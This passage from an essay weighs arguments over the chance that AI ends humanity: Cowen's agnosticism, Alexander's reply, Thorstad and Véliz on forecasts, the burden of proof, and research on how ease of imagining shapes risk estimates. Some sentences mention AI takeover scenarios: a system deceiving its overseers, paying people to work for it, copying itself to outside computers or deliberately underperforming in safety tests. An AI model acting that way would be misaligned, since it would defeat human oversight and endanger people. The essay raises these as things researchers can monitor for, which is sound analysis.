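Without a track record, people have to rely more on theory, and sometimes theory is good enough. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set off a reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Nobody had ever exploded an atomic bomb, but the physicists had a precise mechanism, so they could calculate whether the reaction would keep itself going. They concluded that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and they tested the bomb in July 1945.

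Experts can also make wrong predictions from theory. In 1954 American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

The theory behind AI risk has nothing like the physicists' equations. Relying on it more doesn't make it stronger, and anyone who relies on it should check it harder and be less sure of the answer. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, tried to check it by reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers. They think nobody can prove or disprove futures with an uncontrollable AI, only judge how plausible they are. Almost none of the papers discussed what such an AI would depend on, such as chips, server farms, investment and politics. This is a serious gap, because a system that needs a few hundred people to keep its power station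 running has a reason not to kill them, at least until robots can do their work.

Some of their other criticisms address weaker arguments. They object that many papers assume machines will become conscious, but the argument about misalignment doesn't need consciousness. They also left out books and blog posts, where much of the debate takes place, and work that appeared after their search in September 2024.

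The sceptics' arguments haven't had much scrutiny either. Swoboda and colleagues found plenty of criticism of the case for AI risk in interviews and opinion pieces, but hardly any academic work that develops the sceptical case rigorously. The complaint that believers haven't tested their theory therefore also applies to the theory that people will keep control.

### Tyler Cowen's agnosticism

Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can build a theory good enough for this purpose. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argues that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats extinction, like every other specific scenario, as a distant possibility. He also thinks destruction is easier to describe than the way a society holds together, so the longer people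 argue about the future, the gloomier they get.

Later that year he asked for something more definite. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) shares an interview in which he argued that people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes the interview, where he said that people can look at models of covid and climate change, decide whether they like them and test them against data. He said he had asked well-informed people for a model of how AI would end the world, and concluded that nobody had made one in about twenty years of serious discussion.

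That was an exaggeration. In 2021, for example, Joseph Carlsmith had broken the argument into six steps, given each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

But Carlsmith's six numbers were his own judgements, which no data could test, so they weren't what Cowen wanted. One reader took up the challenge and built a small simulation in which alignment improved at first, then collapsed once AI systems became better at deceiving people than people were at overseeing them. He sent it to Cowen, and says they agreed it was interesting but not real evidence.

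By Bayes' rule, the lack of a tested model is almost no evidence about whether the danger is real, because nobody could have such a model in either case. Cowen's complaint would be stronger if he asked for models of the parts people can test, such as how often AI systems deceive their operators or how fast the systems improve.

His agnosticism is harder to answer, because clever people can argue themselves into almost anything. He seems to think people can find convincing mechanisms for far more imaginary threats than the one in twenty assumed in the earlier calculation. If they find one for 25% of imaginary threats and 30% of real ones, then finding a mechanism raises a prior of 10% to only about 12%, and failing to find one lowers it to only about 9%. Someone who distrusts ingenious stories this much shouldn't be greatly reassured when nobody has one.

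Cowen applies his agnosticism unevenly. He says that nobody can predict the effects of radical technologies, then predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. His practical argument, which doesn't depend on this prediction, is that refusing AI would not keep the world as it is, because he thinks the calm that most living Americans have known is ending anyway. He also supports work on alignment and has helped to fund it. A person could agree with him on both points and still put the chance of extinction at 20%.

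### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. Alexander could not tell what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he replied to three possible ones, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

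Cowen might mean that things rarely wipe out humanity, so we should keep to that low base rate until someone gives us a strong reason to revise it. Alexander replies that nobody has a base rate for alien starships. For AI, he says, one could count a hundred major inventions, none of which has killed everyone, or about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a base rate near 100%. The second comparison is weak, since those earlier species didn't build their successors, but it shows that people can choose a comparison to suit the answer they want.

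Alternatively, Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so it can't be very likely. But a long list of futures doesn't make each one unlikely, because the items differ in how specific and how likely they are. A man who loses his keys could list two hundred places where they might be, and they would still probably be in his coat. Similarly, the aliens could be explorers, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, but adding these possibilities to the list doesn't make the ship any safer.

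Finally, Cowen might mean that a risk counts as zero until somebody proves it. But a lack of evidence doesn't count against a risk if nobody has looked for any. Alexander recalls doctors early in the covid pandemic who said there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right that uncertainty alone never makes a danger small, but it doesn't make a danger large either. He could mislead people about this when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule fails for several rival statements at once. A person who knows nothing about the future can't give 50% each to extinction, a golden age and a world much like today's, because the total would be 150%. They have to decide how to divide up the possibilities before they can get a number, and that decision needs reasons.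 Alexander accepts that a belief takes work, and says that he has thought about AI a lot and puts extinction at 33%, but he doesn't show in this post how he got there. His criticism of Cowen would still hold if the right figure were 3%.

### David Thorstad and the risks nobody can measure

Thorstad gives a better argument for a low estimate than Cowen does. He told Pierson and Gibert that humans, like most species, are very hard to kill, and that many species last for millions of years. On pandemics, he could name only one mammal that disease had driven extinct, a rat on a single island. He said his own estimate of the chance of disaster this century would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower than the philosopher Toby Ord's, which is one in six.

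These are good reasons for starting with a low probability, though they fit natural hazards better than AI. A species' long survival shows that it can cope with the dangers it has already met. Dodos had survived for a very long time on Mauritius, but they died out after sailors landed there.

He also thinks that extraordinary claims, meaning implausible ones, require extraordinary evidence. His hosts objected that in 1750 nobody would have believed that people would travel to the moon or eradicate smallpox. Thorstad agreed that implausible things happen, but said that people searching a haystack must ask how likely they are to recognise a needle and how likely they are to mistake hay for one. These are essentially the two chances in the Bayesian calculation. He thinks people worried about existential risk do badly on both. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once feared that self-replicating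 nanobots would kill everyone, founded an institute to build a superintelligence that would prevent this, and later decided superintelligence itself would kill everyone.

Thorstad also describes what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". People worried about extinction looked at asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and found that none was very likely to wipe out humanity. They then increasingly shifted their concern to engineered pandemics and AI, the dangers that are hardest to check.

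Pierson and Gibert replied that this may be reasonable. If we can show that asteroids are safe but can't show that AI is, most of the remaining risk should come from AI. Thorstad accepted this for anyone who already knows that the total risk is high, but he doesn't think anyone knows that.

A small example shows where they disagree. Suppose a woman gives asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and AI a 5% chance each of ending humanity this century, which comes to roughly 20%. She then learns that the chance from everything except AI is close to zero. She could do one of three things:

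- Keep the total at 20% and give all of it to AI.
- Leave AI at 5%, so that the total falls to 5%.
- Lower AI as well, say to 1%, because her other guesses were much too high.

She should put AI at 20% only if she has separate evidence that something will end humanity this century. Gibert compared this with an author who believes every sentence in her book but also that the book contains a mistake. If the author knows that one of fifty sentences is false and has found forty-nine to be correct, the last must be the false one. If she doesn't know that any are false, finding forty-nine correct sentences should make her more confident in the fiftieth.

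Thorstad would lower her estimate for AI too. That makes sense if all four guesses came from the same bad habit, such as treating anything frightening as 5% likely. It makes less sense if her estimate for AI rests on the four-step argument, because a telescope survey of asteroids isn't evidence about whether AI systems will share human aims. His criticism works against people who believe in AI risk mainly because they are sure something must be about to kill us, but most arguments about misalignment don't start from that belief.

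### Carissa Véliz on forecasts as guesses

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford and the author of *Prophecy*, doubts that any of these numbers mean much. She told the Irish Times in September 2026, after the warnings from Anthropic, that predictions are guesses, not facts, and are "wishful", because what people want affects what they expect. In her book she compares two forecasts. A group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200, while a study of 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38%. She concludes that forecasts differ so widely "because we are clueless".

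The two figures are for different events and periods, so only part of the gap is disagreement. In the same study, the figure for a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 2.1%, more than five times the figure for extinction. But the remaining gap is very large, and at least one of the groups must be badly wrong.

Her point counts equally against confident reassurance, because if nobody has a clue, nobody knows that the danger is small. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, and she may well be right, but she couldn't judge which guess is better if she were really clueless.

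Bareis and colleagues also complain that precise figures make a guess look objective. A figure like 30.5% does look like a measurement. But words can be just as misleading. A sceptic who calls extinction "a distant possibility" may mean 10% or one in a million, so nobody can show that he is wrong. A rough range such as "between 1% and 20%" avoids both problems.

Véliz also argues that panic over these forecasts increases risk, because frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety. This could be true, and it would be a good reason to talk about AI carefully. But it has no bearing on whether the forecasts are accurate, since accurate warnings can also cause panic.

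### Who has to prove what

Each side tends to put the burden of proof on the other. Cowen thinks people who worry about AI must make their case, while Cappelen and colleagues ask sceptics to explain how humanity would survive. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, says that strong and implausible claims about the future should get a very low probability until somebody offers extensive argument for them. Richard Chappell, who made the modest case for precaution, objects that people disagree about which claims are implausible. Chappell argues that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as correct by default and require everyone else to argue against it.

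Chappell is right about belief. A burden of proof is a rule for deciding what to do when nobody has settled the facts. Courts acquit a defendant who is probably guilty because they would rather free a guilty person than imprison an innocent one, and a juror can vote to acquit while thinking the defendant did it. Similarly, a doubter can say that nobody has proved the danger from AI, but can't conclude from this that the danger is small.

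The burden of proof for action should depend on what someone proposes to do. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show it is safe, and by that standard AI companies should have to show that a superintelligence is safe before they build it. But banning a technology that could cure diseases also has serious downsides, so anyone who proposes a ban should have to justify it.

Demanding evidence before acting can also make that evidence harder to get. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing of advanced AI models, and said that policy should rest on empirical evidence. Safety tests are one of the main ways to get that evidence, so a government that waits for it before requiring tests may wait a long time.

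### Whether a small probability is enough

Suppose a missing mechanism lowers someone's estimate of the risk to 0.6%. There are about eight billion people, so a 0.6% chance that everyone dies amounts to 48 million deaths on average. Removing even a hundredth of that risk would save 480,000 lives on average. People often act on much smaller chances. Thorstad quotes an example from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who think the long-term future should guide what we do now: cyclists wear helmets even though riding 35 miles carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death.

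Unlike cycling deaths, however, human extinction has no past cases from which to estimate a probability. Thorstad worries that if small, invented probabilities are enough, people can justify anything. He imagines a "time of carols", in which somebody ties up everyone in the future and forces them to listen to Christmas carols for ever. This would be terrible, but nobody should spend money to prevent it, because there is no reason to give it a probability of even a tiny fraction of 1%. He says some believers in existential risk make much the same mistake when they assign 1% to a claim without arguing for it, then multiply by an enormous number of future people.

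Chappell replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works, and that the carols were not remotely as credible as the view he was discussing, the time of perils hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low and stay low for a long time. Another commenter pointed out that people generally want to avoid dying in disasters and will work to prevent them, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to bring about the carols.

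The claim about AI extinction also has more support than the one about carols. Companies are trying to build the systems that would pose the danger, and many researchers who know how they work put the risk at a few per cent or more. This doesn't establish any particular figure, but it gives 0.6% more basis than a number invented to win an argument.

Thorstad is more convincing when he warns against making the same move repeatedly. If a plan works only if three separate claims are true, and each has a 1% chance of being true even if the others are, its chance of working is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At some point the chance becomes too small for the enormous number of future people to make up for it.

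In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also says that people exaggerate what they would gain by preventing a catastrophe, because they often ignore the other dangers humanity would still face. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out in every century, it can expect to survive about nine more. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to ten, a gain of one century rather than millions of years. This weakens arguments that rely on vast future populations, but it has little effect on the argument about the eight billion people alive now, who would die in a catastrophe however long humanity might otherwise have lasted.

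The downsides of acting also matter, because money and attention spent on AI could go to malaria instead, and a badly chosen rule could do harm. Thorstad asked his interviewers to imagine a rich foundation that locked its granary during the Great Depression and told hungry people that the grain was for future generations, but couldn't say how it would help those generations.

Hill faced a similar question about medicine in 1965. He thought relatively slight evidence would be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong. He wanted fair evidence before replacing a workplace oil that probably caused cancer, and very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home or give up cigarettes. By the same reasoning, a person who puts the risk from AI at 0.6% could support safety tests and more alignment research straight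 away, but want much better evidence before agreeing to stop all advanced AI for thirty years.

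## Check what ease of imagining does to the estimate

Few people calculate their initial estimate of the probability that AI will end humanity. They usually try to picture it for a moment, and how easily they can do so can decide whether they consider it possible or dismiss it as nonsense. If the imagination thesis is right, doubters mistake the difficulty of picturing it for a low probability. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since the 1970s, and their experiments suggest that people overestimate the probability of events that are easy to picture and underestimate it for events that are hard to picture.

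### How a picture turns into a probability

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this habit the availability heuristic. A woman who wonders how many marriages in her town end in divorce may think of her friends, and if five divorced couples come to mind at once, she will say divorce is common. The method usually works, because people remember common things more easily than rare ones. But a driver who has just passed an overturned car will think an accident more likely, although the road is no more dangerous than it was a minute ago.

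In their best-known test, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter ("kitchen") than by their third ("ask"). This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because only eight consonants are more common in third place and all five letters came from those eight. People who assumed that consonants usually come first were following a sound rule. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues (1998) tested a wider range of letters, ease of recall did not explain the answers.

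A puzzle about paths is more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman drew one grid with three rows of eight crosses and another with nine rows of two. A path runs from top to bottom through one cross in each row. Of 54 people, 46 thought the wide grid had more paths, and the median guesses were 40 for the wide grid and 18 for the tall one. Each grid has 512 paths, since 8³ = 2⁹. Paths through the tall grid are longer and look more alike, which makes them harder to picture. Someone trying to think of all the ways a long series of small events could end badly may undercount for the same reason.

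Some events seem so unusual that past cases are no guide. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people then invent stories leading from the present to the event, a process psychologists call mental simulation. If no reasonable story comes to mind, people consider the event impossible or very unlikely. If one story is especially compelling, they consider it probable. This is close to the imagination thesis, but it explains belief as well as doubt. However, Tversky and Kahneman were speculating at the end of a paper whose experiments were about things like words and committees.

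They also expected people to imagine an opponent as less inventive than themselves, as a mediocre chess player does until he switches sides and sees the moves he had missed. Someone who says "we'd just unplug it" may be making this mistake by imagining an AI that does nothing in response. Once people have one compelling story, they find it hard to think of others. Someone who pictures an AI takeover as an army of robots may reject that scenario and never consider an AI that pays people to work for it.

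People can also judge how risky something is by how they feel about it, without working out the risk. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of the risks, even though they had read nothing new about the risks. In the same way, someone who likes using a chatbot may conclude that AI is safe.

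Strong feelings also make people less sensitive to probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked how much people would pay to avoid losing $20. The median answer was $1 if the chance of losing it was 1%, and $18 if it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, people would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%. Someone terrified of extinction may feel much the same about a 1% chance of it as about a 50% chance.

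Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, tried to separate the two heuristics in an experiment with 143 people. He varied how many deaths among people they knew the participants had to think of, and used pictures to vary how strongly they felt about certain risks. Thinking of more deaths affected their judgements more than the pictures did. Nobody knows anyone who was killed by a superintelligence, so this source of worry is missing for AI.

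In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026), an investment writer applies the affect heuristic to AI. He asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that would provide cheap energy everywhere but carry a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would refuse it because the word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, while AI seems like something that makes life a little easier. This may well explain why people who accept a figure like Hubinger's 10% stay calm. But Wiggins asks readers to assume the risk is 10%, and many doubters are calm because they don't believe that figure.

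### Carter, Ford and cable television

Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter more likely to win than those who had imagined a Ford victory did, although they had learned nothing new about either candidate.

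In a second experiment, 93 students who knew college football well imagined either a good or a bad season for a team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but imagining made no difference to their predictions of its win-loss record.

Carroll also asked some students in each experiment to explain why the imagined event had happened. Their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect of explaining. Someone who changes their mind after reading a detailed account of an AI takeover may therefore credit the explanation when just imagining the takeover would have changed their mind as much.

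*The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (Rivadulla-Duró, 2025) reviews several later studies that found similar effects with other events. People who imagined winning a contest, being arrested or having a car accident then thought that event more likely to happen to them. In one experiment, some homeowners heard about the features of cable television, while others imagined using it. Weeks later, 47.4% of those who had imagined using it signed up, compared with 19.5% of the others. Imagining cable television may simply have made it more appealing, so the result is stronger evidence of an effect on behaviour than of an effect on probability estimates.

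Imagining something repeatedly can make it seem even more plausible. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, people gave future events an average plausibility rating of 2.93 when they had imagined them often and 2.60 when they had imagined them less often. The difference is small, but a researcher who has thought about AI takeovers every working day for ten years has had far more practice imagining them than participants in a laboratory study get.

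People in such experiments know that they have only imagined the event. Rivadulla-Duró, a philosopher, thinks imagining affects them anyway because the part of memory that stores associations doesn't keep track of where an image came from. Her example is a neighbour who often digs in his garden at night. After her partner got her to imagine repeatedly that the neighbour was burying a corpse, she felt uneasy about him and began to borrow ingredients from somebody else, even though she knew she had no evidence against him.

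### When people try to imagine something and can't

Carroll's students could easily imagine an election result. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked what happens when imagining is difficult. They told students about an invented disease, Hyposcenia-B, supposedly spreading on campus. Some read that it caused tiredness, muscle aches and severe headaches, which are easy to picture. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some students in each group only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease.

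Students who imagined the headaches and muscle aches thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. But those who tried to imagine the disease with the inflamed liver thought they were less likely to catch it than those who had only read about it. An inflamed liver doesn't make a disease less contagious, so the students seem to have taken the difficulty of imagining the symptoms as a sign that the disease was unlikely.

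This is the best experimental support for the imagination thesis. The estimate fell among students who had tried to imagine the disease, so telling a doubter to "just imagine it" may make him more doubtful if he can't picture it clearly.

Other experiments suggest that people pay attention to the feeling of difficulty itself. People asked to recall twelve times they were assertive rate themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall six, because the last few are hard to find. *The availability heuristic revisited* tested the same idea with 28 students who judged how common certain words were. The researchers led some to believe that an irrelevant feature of the task made recall easier. These students gave the lowest estimates, since they no longer took ease as a sign that the words were common. Those who believed it made recall harder gave the highest.

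Asking a doubter to list ten ways AI could kill everyone might backfire. He may think of a virus and a nuclear war straight away, struggle to find a third, and conclude that there isn't much to worry about. A worried person who completes the same list in a minute may become more worried, even though the examples might have come easily only because she has read more novels.

Related experiments have found the same general pattern as Carroll and Sherman, but the original studies were small by today's standards, and large modern replications of their exact designs are hard to find. Ease of imagining probably affects judgements of probability, but any particular estimate of the effect's size is much less certain.

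### An event with no precedent

Carroll's students had seen elections before, and one of two candidates was bound to win. In a close race, an estimate moves easily from 50% to 55%. Nobody knows whether the same exercise would move an estimate of human extinction from 1% to 1.1%, from 1% to 10%, or not at all. The disease in Sherman's study is a closer comparison, because no student had ever had it. But every student had been ill before, and the researchers had told them it was already spreading.

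People probably do find unfamiliar futures harder to imagine. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* argues that people can easily construct a future that follows a familiar script, but find it much harder to construct an unprecedented one. A reader can imagine a bad flood by remembering one and making it deeper. Nobody has a memory of superintelligence to work from, so people often scale up something else, such as a dictator or a faulty computer.

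People may also give less weight to a small chance when they can't picture examples of it coming true. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments with mock jurors in which a defendant claimed his DNA matched the murderer's by coincidence. Jurors took the claim more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. A patient facing a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying in surgery can picture one death among a thousand patients, but to picture the same risk of extinction she would have to imagine a thousand Earths, with humanity dying out on one of them.

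The difficulty of imagining an AI catastrophe might lead people to underestimate the danger, but it doesn't show that they do. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a reason for discounting the threat, and replies that something hard to conceive of need not be improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but they still killed people. The reply is correct, but many other things that were hard to conceive of never existed.

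Guided imagining can make estimates more accurate when people also have facts. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes how researchers told people the real risk of covid infection during the pandemic and had them imagine the consequences of catching or spreading the virus. The researchers could tell that people's sense of the risk had improved because they had infection figures to compare it with. An imagination exercise about AI extinction could also change people's estimates, but nobody would be able to check whether the new ones were more accurate.

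### The bomb and the hijacked airliners

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought failures of imagination had become dangerous in themselves. In the first volume of *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he argued that people's ability to make things had outgrown their ability to imagine what those things do, and that their ability to feel had fallen even further behind. A person can mourn a neighbour and perhaps picture ten dead strangers, but a bomber crew can kill tens of thousands in a morning. Anders called this the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave humans fire.

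Anders thought the gap came partly from the way modern work is organized, and not only from people being dull or careless. The work of making a weapon is divided among thousands of engineers, clerks and drivers, each of whom handles a harmless-looking part and never has to picture the whole. He also thought that some events are too large to cause fear, just as some sounds are too high to hear. He concluded that people had a duty to exercise their imagination until it caught up, and to find the courage to be afraid.

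If Anders is right, the calm of people who work on a dangerous technology is poor evidence that it is safe. The Promethean gap explains why people who believe in a danger feel so little about it, which fits the many American voters who expect AI to end humanity but don't rank it among their main concerns. It explains less about people who doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence. Anders was writing about the bomb in 1956, when nobody doubted that it existed or that it could destroy cities, because it had destroyed two. The gap also isn't evidence that a danger is real, since an imaginary danger of the same size would be just as hard to feel.

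The best-known official use of the idea is in the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 2001 terrorist attacks for the American government. The Commission blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It found that several people had thought of flying an airliner into a building, although people often quote the "failure of imagination" as if nobody had. Philippine police had heard in 1995 of a plan to crash a plane into the CIA's headquarters. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, had also worried about aircraft as weapons, though he said he owed this more to Tom Clancy's thrillers than to the intelligence agencies.

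The agencies hadn't followed the idea up. Since Pearl Harbor they had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks: work out how an enemy might attack, decide what signs the preparations would leave, look for those signs, and build defences against the worst possibilities. The Commission concluded that they had hardly tried this method against hijacked planes. It wanted the government to make imagination a routine, even bureaucratic, part of the job.

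This is more useful for AI than the slogan about failing to imagine. Someone who can picture an AI escaping human control could then ask what would happen first. For example, the system might copy itself to outside computers or perform worse in safety tests than it could. Researchers can look for both, and a doubter can agree to that without believing the catastrophe is likely.

The Commission also knew that the warnings looked much clearer afterwards than they had at the time. Before September 2001, officials had heard of many possible plots. Most never happened, and no commission investigates those. So 9/11 shows that a danger some people imagined and others neglected can be real, but not how often such dangers are real.

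### Yudkowsky's survey of biases

Yudkowsky applied this research to the end of the world in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), seventeen years before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper covers many kinds of bias and disaster, and one of its main examples is floods. Tversky and Kahneman had already cited the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Yudkowsky added that dams and levees can make this worse. They stop the small floods, so people feel safe and build on the land, and a large flood then destroys far more.

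He argued that people treat other hazards the same way. People who have lived through small disasters prepare for more small ones, and the rest don't prepare at all. Since nobody has lived through an extinction, he expected people to underestimate the chance of one. This seems a reasonable guess. But even someone without this bias couldn't extrapolate from a chatbot giving bad advice to an extinction, because the second isn't just a bigger version of the first, as a big flood is of a small one.

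Yudkowsky also thought that people judge the size of a disaster by a single image. In one study he cites, people said on average that they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. They seem to have pictured one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and based their answers on that image. This affects how bad a disaster seems rather than how likely, so a person might correctly estimate the chance of extinction at 2% and still care far too little about it.

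Most of the experiments he surveyed were about everyday matters, and he himself extended their findings from subjects like oil ponds to extinction. A doubter could also use his survey to criticise believers, because it covers biases that make people overestimate danger. One of these is the tendency to find a detailed story more convincing than a plain one, which breaks the conjunction rule.

Yudkowsky warned that people who know a long list of biases can find one to fit any opinion they dislike, and so avoid thinking about the opinion itself. He advised people who suspect a psychological error to start by showing where the other person has the facts wrong. By that standard, "you just can't imagine it" is a bad way to begin a reply to someone who doubts that language models will become superintelligent.

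### What films do to belief

Most people who have never thought about AI risk can still picture it because of the *Terminator* films, in which an AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robots after the survivors. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that such films make people worry too much about superintelligence. They compare Skynet, a "charismatic" threat, to the Siberian tiger, and climate change to an endangered mole-rat, which attracts far less concern than the tiger.

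They distinguish between worrying more because of new evidence and worrying more for any other reason. Their example is *The Last of Us*, a television series where a fungus infects most of humanity. Viewers may start to worry about fungi, but the series is not evidence that such an infection could happen. If scientists found that a warming climate was helping the fungus to infect mice, people would have a reason to worry more.

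This distinction is a good one, but it doesn't show that people worry about AI too much. Agar and Vilaça say they have not tried to work out how much worry superintelligence deserves, and without some idea of that, nobody can call the current level excessive. They also admit that a film can bring worry closer to the right level by accident. *The Day After Tomorrow* may have done this for climate change in 2004, even though its instant ice age was bad science.

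They also assume that people have a limited supply of worry, so that fear of Skynet leaves less for other problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested something like this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people. Headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

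Fiction can make a danger less believable, too. Someone who hears a warning about AI and thinks of *The Terminator* may dismiss the warning as fiction. PauseAI adds that stories get audiences used to a hero who wins because the machine makes a foolish mistake, so even people who take the danger seriously may expect a last-minute rescue.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) questioned British cinema-goers about *The Day After Tomorrow* and found that the film made them more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks. But it also made them think extreme events caused by climate change were less likely. Viewers had trouble telling the science from the fiction. If films about AI work the same way, they could leave people both more nervous about AI and less willing to believe that it could end humanity.

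### How little anyone has tested this on AI

No published experiment seems to have varied only how easily people could picture an AI catastrophe and then compared their estimates of the risk. The evidence that imagination drives views of AI is thin, and consists mainly of experiments on other topics, plus opinion pieces such as those by Wiggins and PauseAI.

Hoes and Gilardi's headlines come closer, since they were about AI and changed people's concerns, though concern isn't the same as a probability estimate. And a headline saying that experts fear extinction contains testimony as well as an image, so we can't tell which had the effect.

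An American survey during the covid pandemic offers some indirect evidence. People who overestimated the share of Americans with red hair also tended to be more pessimistic about how deadly the virus was. Red hair has nothing to do with covid, so some people may find rare things in general easier to imagine, or they may just write down large numbers. The survey doesn't show whether the same people would give a high estimate for AI.

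Films are also a poor explanation of why people disagree about AI risk. Believers and doubters have mostly seen the same ones, so if films matter, they must affect people differently, and that difference would need its own explanation.

Researchers could easily test the imagination thesis directly. They could tell everyone in a large sample that experts consider two routes to an AI catastrophe equally likely, then ask half to imagine the route that is easier to picture, such as an engineered virus, and half to imagine the harder one, such as a gradual loss of control through thousands of automated decisions. If the first group gave higher estimates of catastrophe, imagination would be at least part of the reason. If there was no difference, that would be evidence against the thesis.

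### A check on your own estimate

Until someone runs that experiment, people can try a rough version on themselves by asking whether their estimate would change if the outcome were just as likely but easier or harder to picture.

Suppose a teacher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, but the scenario he pictures is metal skeletons marching through ruins, which he finds ridiculous. He can check whether that image affects his estimate by picturing something he finds easy to believe, perhaps a pandemic far worse than covid, and assuming it is exactly as likely as the first scenario. If he then wants to raise his estimate to 4%, the skeleton image was probably lowering it, because he has assumed that the likelihood is the same.

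A believer can do the reverse. A woman might put the chance at 40% after listening to a gripping audio drama. She could then imagine reading the same argument in a dull committee report. If 40% now seems too high and 15% seems about right, much of her estimate came from the drama. She can also ask, as Agar and Vilaça would, what she learned from the drama that she could explain to somebody who hadn't heard it.

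Neither of them can tell from the check which number is correct. Trusting the picture that comes more easily makes some sense for divorces or car accidents, because easy recall usually reflects experience. Nobody has experience of AI extinction, so ease is a much worse guide there. The teacher would do better to go back to the four steps of the argument and estimate how likely each one is. Until he does, "somewhere between 1% and 4%" describes his opinion more accurately than either figure alone.

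People are also bad at predicting their own reactions, so the woman could write down her estimate before the next episode, straight afterwards and a week later. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the fear of accidental nuclear war that follows a film about it is temporary. If her estimate also rises and then falls, she should trust the one from a week later.

For some doubters, changing the picture will make no difference. Picturing a virus instead of a robot, for example, doesn't answer Newport's doubt that language models will turn into a superintelligence.

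## Judge a concrete scenario

A doubter who asks how AI would end humanity usually wants a story. A speaker who leaves out the details sounds evasive, but adding them makes the story less likely to come true even as more people believe it, because each detail is one more thing that has to happen. Coxon faced this choice in front of a very large audience, which may be part of why he found specific scenarios so hard to convey.

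### Why details persuade

Suppose a man predicts that his neighbour will move house next year, and his wife predicts that the neighbour will find a job in Leeds and move house next year. She sounds better informed, but she is less likely to be right. If her prediction comes true, so does his, and his also comes true if the neighbour retires to Spain. The conjunction rule states this for any two events A and B:

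P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. The two versions are equally probable only if the events in the original story never happen without that detail.

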